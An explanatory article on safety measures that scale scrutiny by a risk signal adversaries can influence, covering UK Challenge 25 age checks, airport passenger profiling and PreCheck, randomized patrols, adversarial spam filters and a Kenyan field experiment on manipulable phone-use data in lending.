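# Safety measures whose strength depends on a signal the adversary can influence

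## What it means for a defence to depend on a signal

Shops in the United Kingdom may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18, but checking every customer's age would slow the queues. Many retailers therefore follow a rule called Challenge 25, under which cashiers ask for proof of age only from customers who look younger than 25. The trade body that created the scheme, the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), describes the seven-year gap in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as a buffer for staff, who cannot guess a stranger's exact age.

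The same design is used well beyond shops. Airports search some passengers more closely than others based on a profile, banks hold up payments that look unusual, chatbot companies send suspicious conversations to a stronger filter, and AI laboratories add safeguards once a new model passes a test threshold. These defences save effort by reserving close scrutiny for what appears risky. They also depend on an estimate that the people or systems under examination may be able to change, as when a teenager puts on make-up to look older.

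### The parts of the design

A *signal* is anything the defence observes about a person, message, transaction or model and uses to judge risk. In a shop's age check, it is mostly the customer's face. The defence uses its signals to compute a *risk estimate*, which may be a score or a class. In the shop, this is the cashier's guess that the customer is under or over 25. A *response rule* sets the strength of the defence according to that estimate. The *floor* is the check that everyone receives, however low their risk estimate. In the shop, it is little more than the cashier's glance.

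A response rule can be a threshold, a set of tiers or a sliding scale. Challenge 25 is a threshold, because customers who look under 25 must show identification and others need not. A bank might use tiers, letting a low-risk payment through, asking for a one-time code at medium risk and telephoning the account holder at high risk. A sliding scale increases the level of checking continuously with the estimate. For example, a customs office might open 1% of parcels from its most trusted senders, 40% from its least trusted, and some share in between for the rest.

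Giving everyone the strict check would remove the need for an estimate, but strict checks take time and money. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that gathering the data in counter-terrorism can require many staff and expensive equipment, and that it burdens millions of people.

Strict checks also produce false alarms. A check's *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly everyone is harmless. For example, a check that wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent travellers stops 10,000 of them, perhaps to find a handful of people who are dangerous.

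How much a false alarm matters varies a great deal. In their spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam message through. A false alarm matters much less when a shop checks a customer's age. An adult asked for ID loses a few seconds or, without any, can't buy the alcohol, so Challenge 25 deliberately has a high false positive rate. Every 22-year-old whom a cashier asks for ID is a false positive. The scheme began in 2006 with a threshold of 21, and the national retailers raised it to 25 in 2009, accepting more false alarms in the hope of fewer misses.

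### Two ways to fail

A 17-year-old can get past the cashier by passing the strict check with a forged driving licence, or by looking 26, in which case nobody checks her.

Better document checks help only against forgery, so they have no effect when a shop doesn't ask a customer for proof of age. *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026), a post from OfDIA, the UK government's digital identity office, discusses a planned change in the law that would let shops in England and Wales accept digital proof of age. Shops would have to verify the proof with software, because nobody can tell a genuine app from a good copy by eye. The post separates this check from the decision to ask for proof. Challenge 25 helps a business make that decision, and digital ID gives the customer one more way to prove their age.

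Any check can miss a harmful case, but a defence that depends on a signal can also fail in a way that other defences can't. It uses the signal to decide which cases get the stronger check, so it can send a harmful case to the weaker one.

Faces are a rather poor signal of age even without deliberate deception. In *Your ID, please?*, Davis and Attard‐Johnson (2022) showed 68 observers photographs of women aged 18 to 21, for two seconds each, and asked them to estimate the women's ages. On average, the guesses were about two years too high for bare faces and about four years too high for faces with both make-up and a facemask. Only 12% of observers came within a year of the truth on average, and one observer's average was 15 years too high. The women had made themselves up as if for an event, not to pass for 25, so these figures probably understate what someone could achieve by trying. The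 buffer in Challenge 25 is large enough for the average error, but not for the errors of the worst observers. An 18-year-old who looks 22 must still show ID, though she would not have had to under the old threshold of 21.

Audits give some idea of how often the arrangement works. The firm Serve Legal sends 18- and 19-year-olds to buy alcohol and scores shops on whether staff promptly ask them for ID, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. Rand (2025), the firm's chief executive, put the pass rate for alcohol at 79% for the year so far. The failures include both cashiers who misjudged a tester's age and cashiers who never applied the rule. Pass rates dip at weekends, when temporary staff are often on the tills, and are lower in the evening than in the morning, so at least part of the problem seems to be staff vigilance rather than the testers' appearance.

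### When manipulation pays

Take an adversary who will face the strict check unless she first lowers her risk estimate. Her *manipulation cost* is whatever she must spend or give up to change the estimate by the amount she needs. Manipulation pays when

(success chance under the light check − success chance under the strict check) × prize > manipulation cost.

Suppose the prize is $1,000, and an attacker succeeds 60% of the time under the light check and 10% of the time under the strict one. Her expected winnings are $600 and $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $500 to face the light check instead of the strict one. If the defender improves the light check so that she gets through only 30% of the time, her expected winnings there fall to $300, and manipulating the signal is worth at most $200 to her.

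Improving the strict check does not reduce what the attacker gains by manipulating the signal. Suppose manipulation costs $300. With the original floor, she nets $300 by manipulating the signal, compared with an expected $100 by attacking openly and facing the strict check. If the defender makes the strict check perfect, she still nets $300 from manipulation because she never faces that check, and the most she would pay to avoid it rises from $500 to $600. If the defender spends the money on the better floor instead, manipulation nets her nothing, so her best option is to attack openly for an expected $100.

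The condition does not account for the chance that manipulation fails. If manipulation works half the time, and failure just leaves the attacker facing the strict check, it is worth half as much to her. The condition also compares manipulating only with attacking openly, when many would-be attackers could also choose not to attack.

The idea goes back at least to Dalvi and colleagues, who modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In their model, the spammer alters a message only if the cheapest alteration that gets it through costs less than the gain from getting through, which is the condition above with success chances of 100% and 0%. They tested the model on a mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter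 that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages, and the other blocked none.

That recovery depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues call it unrealistic in security work, and have the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker believes and wants. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that the standard model assumes a person who knows the classifier perfectly and picks the change that maximises reward minus cost, whereas real people sometimes spend effort on changes that make their result worse. So the condition measures an incentive but does not predict what each person will do.

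### Five questions to ask of each case

1. Who controls the signal? A customer chooses her clothes and make-up but not the date of birth on her passport. Often a defence mixes both sorts. When staff suspect an adult of buying for a minor, RASG has them consider the products and the time of day, which the buyer can choose, along with any local record of underage drinking, which she can't.

2. What does changing it cost? *Strategic Classification* (2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If schools admitted pupils on that basis, parents could cheaply fill an attic with unread books. Other signals are expensive to fake because faking them spoils the prize: a spammer will not reword a message until it no longer sells anything. The defender's best response depends on these costs too, and how much weight a manipulable signal deserves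 is a problem that researchers have since taken to the field in Kenya.

3. Can the adversary see the result and try again? A buyer whom one shop turns away can walk to the next. If each shop independently fails to ask 21% of the time, as the audit figure would suggest for 18- and 19-year-olds, then someone who visits three shops has about an even chance of finding one that does not ask, without changing her appearance at all. Repeated attempts can also teach an attacker how the defence works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker already knows the filter and gave efficient methods for learning enough about simple (linear) filters to defeat them.

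4. How steep is the response rule? Imagine risk scores from 0 to 100, with the strict check starting at 50, and let each point of manipulation cost $20. With the prize and success chances of the first example, an attacker who scores 55 pays $120 to reach 49 and gains $500 in expected winnings. Replace the threshold with a sliding scale on which her success chance falls evenly from 60% at a score of 0 to 10% at 100. Each point is now worth only $5 to her, so she leaves her score alone and expects $325, where the threshold let her net $480. But the scale is kinder to an attacker who scores 95. She could never afford to reach the threshold and expected $100 from the strict check; on the scale she expects $125.

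5. How strong is the floor? It is the one part of the defence that does not depend on the estimate, and so it limits the damage when the answers to the other questions are bad. It is also the part that the defender pays for on every single case, which is why there is a standing temptation to keep it thin.

### Evasion, poisoning and adaptive attackers

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a fixed detector rates it as less risky. Putting on make-up before a trip to the shop and adding extra words to spam are both evasion. *Poisoning* means feeding a detector examples that change what it learns when its owner retrains it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes attacks on a model already in use as evasion and attacks during training as poisoning. A poisoner therefore needs some way to get examples into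 the training data, but one successful attempt can distort how the detector rates many later inputs.

An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Tests that don't include such an attacker can overstate the defence's strength. The ordinary spam filter's miss rate was about 20% against spammers who ignored it and 100% against one who knew how it worked, so a defender who had measured only the first rate would have had no warning of the second.

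### Goodhart's law

A closely related problem in economics is Goodhart's law: when people use a measure as a target, it stops measuring well. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Charles Goodhart's original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen, and not all of them need an opponent. For instance, choosing the highest scorers on a noisy test also selects for lucky errors. The variant that matters for defences is the adversarial one, in which someone whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link between the measure and what it stood for. For example, looking over 25 is good evidence of being over 18, but it becomes weaker evidence once people under 18 have a reason to look older.

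Goodhart's law doesn't specify how far the collapse will go. Estimating that requires knowing the manipulation cost. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study prediction models that learn from clean data and then face people who alter their own data at a cost. For some forms of that cost, they derive a procedure that makes predictions manipulation-proof, provided the defender knows the cost.

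## Airport screening by passenger profile

In the late 1990s, airlines in the United States began sorting passengers by computer at check-in. The Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) built with Northwest Airlines, compared each passenger's records with a profile of a likely terrorist. The government kept the details secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pieced them together in *Carnival Booth* from news reports, congressional records and interviews with airport staff.

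The first version of CAPS took its signals only from ticket purchases. Paying cash for a one-way ticket, for instance, might have counted against a passenger. CAPS turned these signals into a risk estimate, the "threat index", and flagged the 3% to 8% of passengers with the highest index on each flight. It also flagged a few passengers at random, because a White House commission wanted to avoid singling out any one group.

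At first, a flag meant only that staff scanned the passenger's checked bags for explosives. On 11 September 2001, CAPS flagged nine of the 19 hijackers, a far higher rate than among ordinary passengers. The flags did not stop the attacks, because the hijackers were not trying to get explosives into the hold. After the attacks, the FAA applied flags to the passengers themselves, so staff might unpack a flagged passenger's hand luggage, question him or search his body.

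### What a trial trip reveals

Passengers notice when they are singled out for extra screening. Charles Simonyi, a senior Microsoft engineer, realised that his airline had marked him out when staff unpacked his carry-on bags on trip after trip. Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed out that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights to learn which of them CAPS did not flag, then give the attack to one of those members. The group would not need to know what the profile contained. No one would have to change a signal either, because the group chooses among people who already have different risk estimates. It would need only a few plane tickets and some time.

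Their model compares CAPS with purely random selection at an airport that can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. It assumes that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If staff choose the 8% at random, their chance of catching him is

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%.

Under CAPS, staff choose 2% at random and the profile picks the other 6%. If the profile flags the attacker with probability *c*, the chance of catching him is

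0.02 × 75% + *c* × 75% + (0.98 − *c*) × 25% = 26% + *c*/2.

CAPS therefore catches more attackers than random selection only if *c*, the chance that the profile flags an attacker, exceeds 6%, the share of all passengers it flags. If the profile flagged half of all attackers, the airport would catch 51% of them. But an attacker who has learned from many trips that the profile does not flag him brings *c* down to almost zero and the catch rate to 26%. Chakrabarti and Strauss call this four percentage points worse than random selection, though their figures give three.

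They then used a simulation to estimate how many trial trips a group would need. The real scores were confidential, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions. In some, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30; in others, the averages were 70 and 20. For each distribution and number of trial trips, they simulated 7,000 attacks. Once the group required four unflagged trips before attacking, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection did. With six, the threat index was useless. A more accurate profile hardly changed this, because the group needed only one member with a low score and, in the simulation, could keep recruiting until it found one.

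Still, the three-point loss is small compared with what the profile gains against attackers who make no trial trips. With a profile that flags half of those attackers, the model implies that CAPS would do worse than random selection overall only if more than 88% of attackers made trial trips. This threshold probably overstates the profile's value because it counts all attackers equally, and well-organised groups are both the most likely to make trial trips and the most dangerous. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Newsweek reports that the September 11 hijackers had travelled on their target flights in the preceding weeks.

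### How well the assumptions hold

Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the two catch rates arbitrarily. The 6% break-even point is the same for any rates, as long as thorough searches catch more than ordinary ones, but the size of the loss varies with them. If the profile never flags an attacker, CAPS is less likely to catch him than random selection is, by 6% of the difference between the two rates. That is three percentage points here, and at most six.

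The argument also holds only if risk estimates stay the same between the trial and the attack. The paper presumes that they did, because the Department of Justice reviewed the profile only periodically. But CAPS judged people by their ticket purchases, and each trial trip adds to that record, which could change the estimate. The paper also treats the trial trips as safe for the attacker, because police would not arrest someone for flying unarmed. That seems right for someone unknown to the authorities, but less so for someone they are already looking for.

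The attack also depends on a group having members whom the profile rates differently. As evidence that groups do, the paper lists terrorists and suspects of the period, including a young Californian who fought for the Taliban and a British man with a bomb in his shoe. This shows variety among terrorists in general, not within one cell. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, add that the model treats each member's rating as independent of the others, even though intelligence services can see that dangerous people know each other. If a link to one suspect raises everyone's rating, recruiting more members helps the group much less.

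Their main objection is that a trial trip can deter an attacker. Suppose the system flags a lone terrorist with probability 60%. He gets past a thorough search 15% of the time and past ordinary screening 80% of the time, and he will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial trip, he estimates his chance at 41% and attacks. If he makes a trial trip and is flagged, he knows his chance is 15% and gives up. If he isn't flagged, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. Since he avoids being flagged only 40% of the time, the trial trip cuts the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32%.

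This depends on the attacker working alone. If he has one accomplice, whom the system rates independently, the chance that at least one of them escapes a flag is 64%, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for larger groups, but the numbers used here are not such an example. A more determined attacker, willing to accept a 15% chance, would succeed 41% of the time with or without the trip. An attacker who gives up on aircraft may attack something else.

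Both papers end up recommending a better floor, meaning better ordinary screening. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

ordinary catch rate + chance of a flag × extra catch rate of a thorough search.

With the numbers in Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, raising the ordinary catch rate by one point adds a full point to the overall catch rate, while raising the chance of a flag by one point adds only 0.65. They find that raising the ordinary catch rate from 25% to 40% increases the overall rate under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. By the same formula, it also reduces the loss from trial trips from three points to 2.1. Neither calculation includes the cost of giving every passenger the better check.

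Better minimum screening for every passenger has another advantage in that attackers can learn little about that screening from harmless trips. To find out whether a scanner detects a bomb, they have to take one through it and risk arrest.

### How often to search riskier passengers

Suppose that nobody manipulates anything and the government knows exactly how likely each traveller is to be a terrorist. Press's 2009 paper *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* showed mathematically that search rates should then rise only with the square root of risk, if the aim is to find the terrorist with as few searches as possible. To use an example from Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*, staff should search someone nine times as risky only three times as often.

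If staff search a traveller with probability *q* on each trip, the traveller makes an average of 1/*q* trips up to and including the first search. If traveller *i* is the terrorist with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of trips until staff search the terrorist is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* over all travellers. The airport wants to minimise this sum with a fixed number of searches. At the best allocation, shifting a little effort from one traveller to another cannot reduce the sum, so the marginal benefit of searching, *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*², must be equal for everyone. That makes *qᵢ* proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*.

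Airport screeners don't remember whom they have cleared. If they search passengers in proportion to risk, they search the same innocent but risky-looking people over and over, while a terrorist who looks safe travels for a long time without being searched.

Suppose one of 1,000 travellers is a terrorist, and each of 100 high-risk travellers is nine times as likely to be the terrorist as each of the other 900. The terrorist is then equally likely to be in either group. Staff can search 60 people each time all 1,000 travel.

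| Search rule | Search rate, riskier 100 | Search rate, other 900 | Average trips up to the terrorist's first search | Chance of searching the terrorist on one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 6% | 6% | 16.7 | 6% |
| In proportion to risk | 30% | 3.3% | 16.7 | 17% |
| Square root of risk | 15% | 5% | 13.3 | 10% |
| Riskier group only | 60% | 0% | no limit | 30% |

Searching in proportion to risk does no better on Press's measure than ignoring risk altogether. The square-root rule saves a fifth of the trips.

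Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that this is the wrong measure for an airport. A suicide bomber attacks once, so staff need to find him on that trip, and they have the best chance if they search only the riskiest people. In Meng's example, with 880 travellers and 220 searches, the attacker avoids being searched 75% of the time if staff choose at random, 34% under the square-root rule and 15% if they search only the riskiest.

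I think Meng is right about the measure, but he acknowledges that his calculation leaves out manipulation, and he warns against using the calculation to argue for strong profiling.

 

Searching only the riskier group works best when attackers can only come from that group, and worst when they can come from outside it. A cell with a member among the other 900 people can send that person and avoid a thorough search. Under the square-root rule, that person would still be thoroughly searched 5% of the time, nearly as often as under random selection. The rule makes a low risk estimate less valuable to an attacker than proportional searching does, although Press did not design it to resist manipulation.

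### Vetting passengers in advance

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, spent $100 million on a successor to CAPS and dropped it in July 2004 over privacy concerns. According to INFORMS's *Safer Skies* (2008), the agency then planned Secure Flight, which sorts people into ordinary passengers, passengers who need extra screening and a very small group who may not fly. Secure Flight compares each passenger's full name and date of birth with terrorist watchlists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*.

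This moved the main signal from how people buy tickets to who they are, which is harder to change but not impossible. Chakrabarti and Strauss recount the case of Ahmed Ressam, who set out in December 1999 to bomb Los Angeles airport. He travelled from Canada by ferry under a false name, and a background check on that name found nothing. A US customs officer caught him when she searched his car because he seemed nervous during routine questions.

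*A review of risk-based security and its impact on TSA PreCheck* traces the research that preceded TSA's launch of PreCheck in October 2011. TSA uses the program to look for safe passengers rather than dangerous ones. Applicants pay a fee and go through a background check and fingerprinting, and those who pass get quicker, lighter screening. Everyone else gets the standard check, so an attacker has to pass the vetting to be rated low-risk. Press's result depends on checkpoints keeping no memory of travellers between trips. PreCheck partly changes this, since the government need not assess a vetted traveller from scratch each time.

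Stewart and Mueller (2018) make the most detailed published case for PreCheck in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*. They estimate that PreCheck makes the checkpoint nearly 40% less likely to stop a bomber in the low-risk group, but close to 30% more likely to stop one in the high-risk group, because staff have more time to screen that group. With half of all passengers in PreCheck, they estimate that the checkpoint's overall chance of stopping a bomber rises from 25% to 30%. Many other things can foil a bombing, from police work to a faulty bomb, so this adds only about half a percentage point to the overall chance that an attack fails. PreCheck also reduced screening costs by $110 million in 2016.

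Those figures depend on an unstated assumption about who gets into PreCheck. If the original 25% falls to about 15% in the PreCheck lane and rises to about 32% in the standard lane, the average reaches 30% only if about six in seven bombers are in the standard lane. If fewer than about four in seven are in that lane, the average falls below 25% and PreCheck makes the checkpoint worse. The benefit therefore depends on the vetting keeping most attackers out of PreCheck, much as the benefit of CAPS depended on *c*.

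The estimates also rest largely on judgement. Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure works, so they converted phrases such as "probably not" into probabilities, in that case 25%. They report that others have put the checkpoint's catch rate at about 50%, or at 75–85%, while government auditors found that it often missed hidden bombs in covert tests. Their earlier assessment, summarised in Schneier (2016), *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*, found a smaller security gain in most cases and a loss of about 0.1% under the worst assumptions. The savings are more certain than the security gain, which could be close to zero.

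TSA weakened the link between PreCheck and vetting when it began letting some passengers use the quick lanes without having applied. Under this practice, called "managed inclusion", officers watched for suspicious behaviour and dogs sniffed for explosives. Behaviour is a poor signal. A Government Accountability Office review of more than 400 studies, cited by Stewart and Mueller, found that people detect deception from such cues no better than chance, or only slightly better. The office also asked TSA to test managed inclusion properly. TSA stopped using behaviour officers for this purpose in 2015 and later adopted a version that relies on dogs, which respond to the explosive itself.

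Even perfect vetting of passengers does not establish what is in their bags. In 1986, Israeli security staff at Heathrow interviewed a pregnant Irish woman who was about to fly to Tel Aviv. The interview was inconclusive, but they searched her luggage and found a bomb that her fiancé had hidden there. No background check on her would have revealed it, so the screening that PreCheck members still receive has to be able to detect a bomb that a passenger is carrying unknowingly.

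By 2026, PreCheck membership brought more than a quicker search. In June, TSA and Google launched an opt-in service that identifies eligible members by face matching instead of physical documents (Newsroom America). In September, TSA began to let eligible members without a ticket through security at 13 airports (CBS News, *New TSA program will allow some people to go through security*). It scaled back that benefit within weeks (Cooper, 2026, *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago*). Face matching should make it harder to impersonate a member, but the extra privileges make membership more valuable to an attacker.

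### Random searches and patrols

One way to counter trial trips is to hide from passengers whether they have been flagged. This is easy with checked bags, which staff can scan more carefully out of the owner's sight, but much harder with people. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested a metal detector with a built-in X-ray scanner that an officer could discreetly switch on for flagged passengers.

Screeners can also make the flag less informative. The Princeton CITP blog post *Whom Should We Search at the Airport?* proposes searching high-risk people usually but not always, so that a trip without a search no longer proves that someone is low-risk. Suppose staff search high-risk people 80% of the time and others 2% of the time, and a member of an adversary group is equally likely to be either. After one trip without a search, the chance that he is high-risk is still 17%. After three, it is below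 1%. The policy therefore delays the group in learning which members are low-risk, but it lets one in five high-risk passengers through with only ordinary screening.

Screeners can also send randomly chosen PreCheck members to the standard lane. Stewart and Mueller's earlier assessment found that this had little effect on security. Their later figures suggest a reason, since diverting 10% of members would raise the chance of stopping a bomber who had joined PreCheck from about 15% to about 17%.

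Random patrols avoid the problem of risk estimates. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to place its security checkpoints unpredictably, according to a Newsweek report quoted in *Randomness at Airport Security* (Schneier, 2007). This was meant to keep plotters who scouted the airport from finding a pattern. ARMOR applies game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

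The odds used to randomize a patrol affect how much damage an attacker can expect to do. Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. An attack would do three units of damage at terminal A and one at terminal B, and the patrol stops any attack where it is stationed. If it always guards A, the attacker goes to B and does one unit of damage. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, he goes to A and does 1.5 units on average. If it guards A three-quarters of the time, he can expect to do only 0.75 units at either terminal. Knowing these odds doesn't help him do better, provided that he must choose a terminal before he sees where the patrol is.

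This works only if the airport keeps to the odds, even on days when leaving terminal A unguarded looks reckless. Game theorists call this *commitment*, which means fixing a response rule in advance and following it even when another response later looks better. According to the Princeton post, officials probably could not do this with passengers. If an attacker got through, the public would learn that the authorities had known he was high-risk and had deliberately not searched him. The post concludes that the policy might be the best available and still be politically impossible.

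## How much weight to give data that people can manipulate: theory and a field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through smartphone apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Suppose a lender notices that people who make many calls tend to repay, and offers them larger loans. Once borrowers learn this, some will make calls they do not need, and the number of calls will predict repayment less well. If the lender ignores calls, it loses whatever information they still contain, so it has to decide how much weight to give them.

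### When everyone can manipulate equally well

Researchers in strategic classification, a branch of computer science, look for the rule that works best after people have changed their data in response to it. The earlier example of unread books in the attic came from a paper with the same name as the field, *Strategic Classification* by Hardt and colleagues.

Suppose a lender wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, and any borrower would raise her score by up to 10 points to get a loan. If the lender sets its threshold at 50, it lends to everyone with a true score of 40 or more. If it sets the threshold at 60, it lends to exactly the right people, but those with true scores between 50 and 60 have to manipulate their scores to get loans they deserve.

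The lender can choose the right threshold only if it knows what manipulation costs and the cost is the same for everyone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of their work on Kenya, that Hardt and colleagues assume both conditions.

Now suppose that half the borrowers can add 20 points to their scores and the rest cannot add any. With a threshold of 60, the lender accepts manipulators whose true scores are as low as 40 and refuses borrowers who cannot manipulate and score 55. No single threshold is right for both groups, because the right threshold is 70 for the manipulators and 50 for everyone else.

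### Why a flatter rule can be more accurate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a decision maker should do when people differ in this way. In their model, each person has a true trait, which the decision maker wants to know, and an ability to manipulate. The decision maker sees only a signal that mixes the two. In a simple version of the model,

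signal = true trait + *b* × ability to manipulate,

decision = *b* × signal.

Here *b* is the slope of the rule, the amount the decision changes when the signal rises by one unit. It appears in the first line because people manipulate more when they have more to gain. Each extra unit of signal earns a borrower *b* but costs her more than the last, so she stops when the next unit would cost more than *b*.

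Let the true trait and the ability to manipulate be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A mean of 0 implies no loss of realism, because the lender can subtract the average amount of manipulation from everyone's signal, much as it raised the threshold from 50 to 60. Only the differences between people cause errors. The decision then differs from the true trait by

*b*² × ability to manipulate − (1 − *b*) × true trait,

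and the expected squared error is

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to people's true traits, and the second is the error from rewarding their ability to manipulate.

| Slope *b* | How the lender arrives at it | Error from responding too little | Error from manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the signal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best slope | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
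| 0.68 | Refits the rule until it stops changing | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Trusts the signal fully | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the lender ignores the signal, nobody manipulates it, but everyone gets the same loan and the error equals the variance of the true trait. A lender who studied data from before the rule existed would choose a slope of 1, because that slope would be perfect if nobody manipulated the signal. But once borrowers respond to the rule, their ability to manipulate affects the decision as much as their true trait does, and the lender does no better than if it had ignored the signal.

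A lender who notices this will probably collect new data and refit the rule. When the slope is *b*, the signal has variance 1 + *b*², of which 1 comes from the true trait, so the slope that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + *b*²). If the slope starts at 1, the first refit lowers it to 0.50. Borrowers then manipulate less, the signal looks more reliable, and the next refit gives 0.80. Further refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the slope eventually settles at 0.68. At this *fixed point*, the rule is the best reply to the behaviour it causes, and the error is 0.32.

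The lender can do slightly better by choosing the slope that minimises the error formula directly, which is 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best slope is flatter than the fixed point if there is only one fixed point and its slope is positive. At the fixed point, the lender already uses the current signals as well as possible, so reducing the slope slightly would barely increase the error if the signals stayed the same. The flatter slope also makes people manipulate less, which improves the signals.

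When the lender uses a slope of 0.59, a slope of 0.74 looks better in the resulting data. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26 if borrowers carried on as before, but once they responded to the steeper rule, the error would rise to 0.37. The lender therefore needs to commit to 0.59, just as the airport needs to commit to sometimes leaving its more valuable terminal unguarded.

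Not every decision maker can commit to giving data less weight than it seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a dominant company such as Google might be able to do so in its search rankings. A bank with many competitors would lose business if it did this with credit data, so a competitive market tends towards the fixed point.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9% compared with the fixed point. Recognising that people manipulate at all reduces it far more, from 1.00 to 0.32. In some other settings, commitment has no benefit. If people with better true traits also find it easier to raise their signals, the signals can still reveal everyone's true trait at the fixed point, as in some economic models of education. Frankel and Kartik's result concerns cases where people's ability to manipulate obscures their true traits.

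### Measuring manipulation costs in Nairobi

To use this theory, a lender needs to know how easily people can change each signal. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in a field experiment and then tested a rule based on the results. They believe they were the first to do so.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so the app paid participants each week instead, usually in amounts similar to a typical phone loan.

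In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which let the researchers record their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as three Kenyan shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Some offers instead deducted money each time the person did the chosen behaviour. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute the average change in behaviour to them.

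They assumed that the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the change, so that

change in behaviour = payment per action ÷ cost of changing that behaviour.

The estimated cost for texts sent was 0.035, which means that a payment of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week. For calls made, the estimate was 0.48, so one cent per call would lead to about two extra calls a week. Calls received were more than twice as costly to change as calls made, presumably because they require someone else's help. The estimates for individual behaviours are rough, and participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, but their response increased roughly linearly with the size of the payment, as the formula implies.

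People also varied in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

### How the two rules differed

The researchers used these estimates to build a rule that allowed for manipulation. They compared it with a rule from LASSO, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of signals and drops the less useful ones. To keep the rules simple enough for participants to understand, they allowed each at most three behaviours. These were the two rules for guessing whether someone had a high income:

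| Behaviour | Extra actions a week if paid 1¢ each | Payment per action, ordinary rule | Payment per action, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call made | 2 | +0.63¢ | +0.54¢ |
| Text sent | 29 | −0.40¢ | −0.11¢ |
| Text received | 27 | +0.07¢ | not used |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 18 | not used | −0.12¢ |

The robust rule gives calls 13% less weight than the ordinary rule, but texts sent 73% less. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

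The method does not always reduce the weight on signals that are easy to manipulate. If a lender wanted technically skilled borrowers, for example, a signal that only skilled people could change might become more useful once they had a reason to change it. But most differences in the ability to manipulate signals had no visible connection with the trait of interest, and in those cases the method reduces the weights.

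### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last phase of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as having a certain trait. The traits included high income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the ordinary or the robust rule. They told some participants only which trait would earn the payment, and showed others the exact formula and gave them a calculator to work out their payments.

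Participants who did not see the formula were poor at guessing it. On average, they moved in the rewarded direction on only 39% of the rewarded behaviours, compared with 75% for those who saw the formula.

The researchers scored each rule by comparing what the app paid people with what it would have paid based on their true traits. The table gives the typical error across all traits, measured as the root mean square.

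| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Payment, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Payment, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

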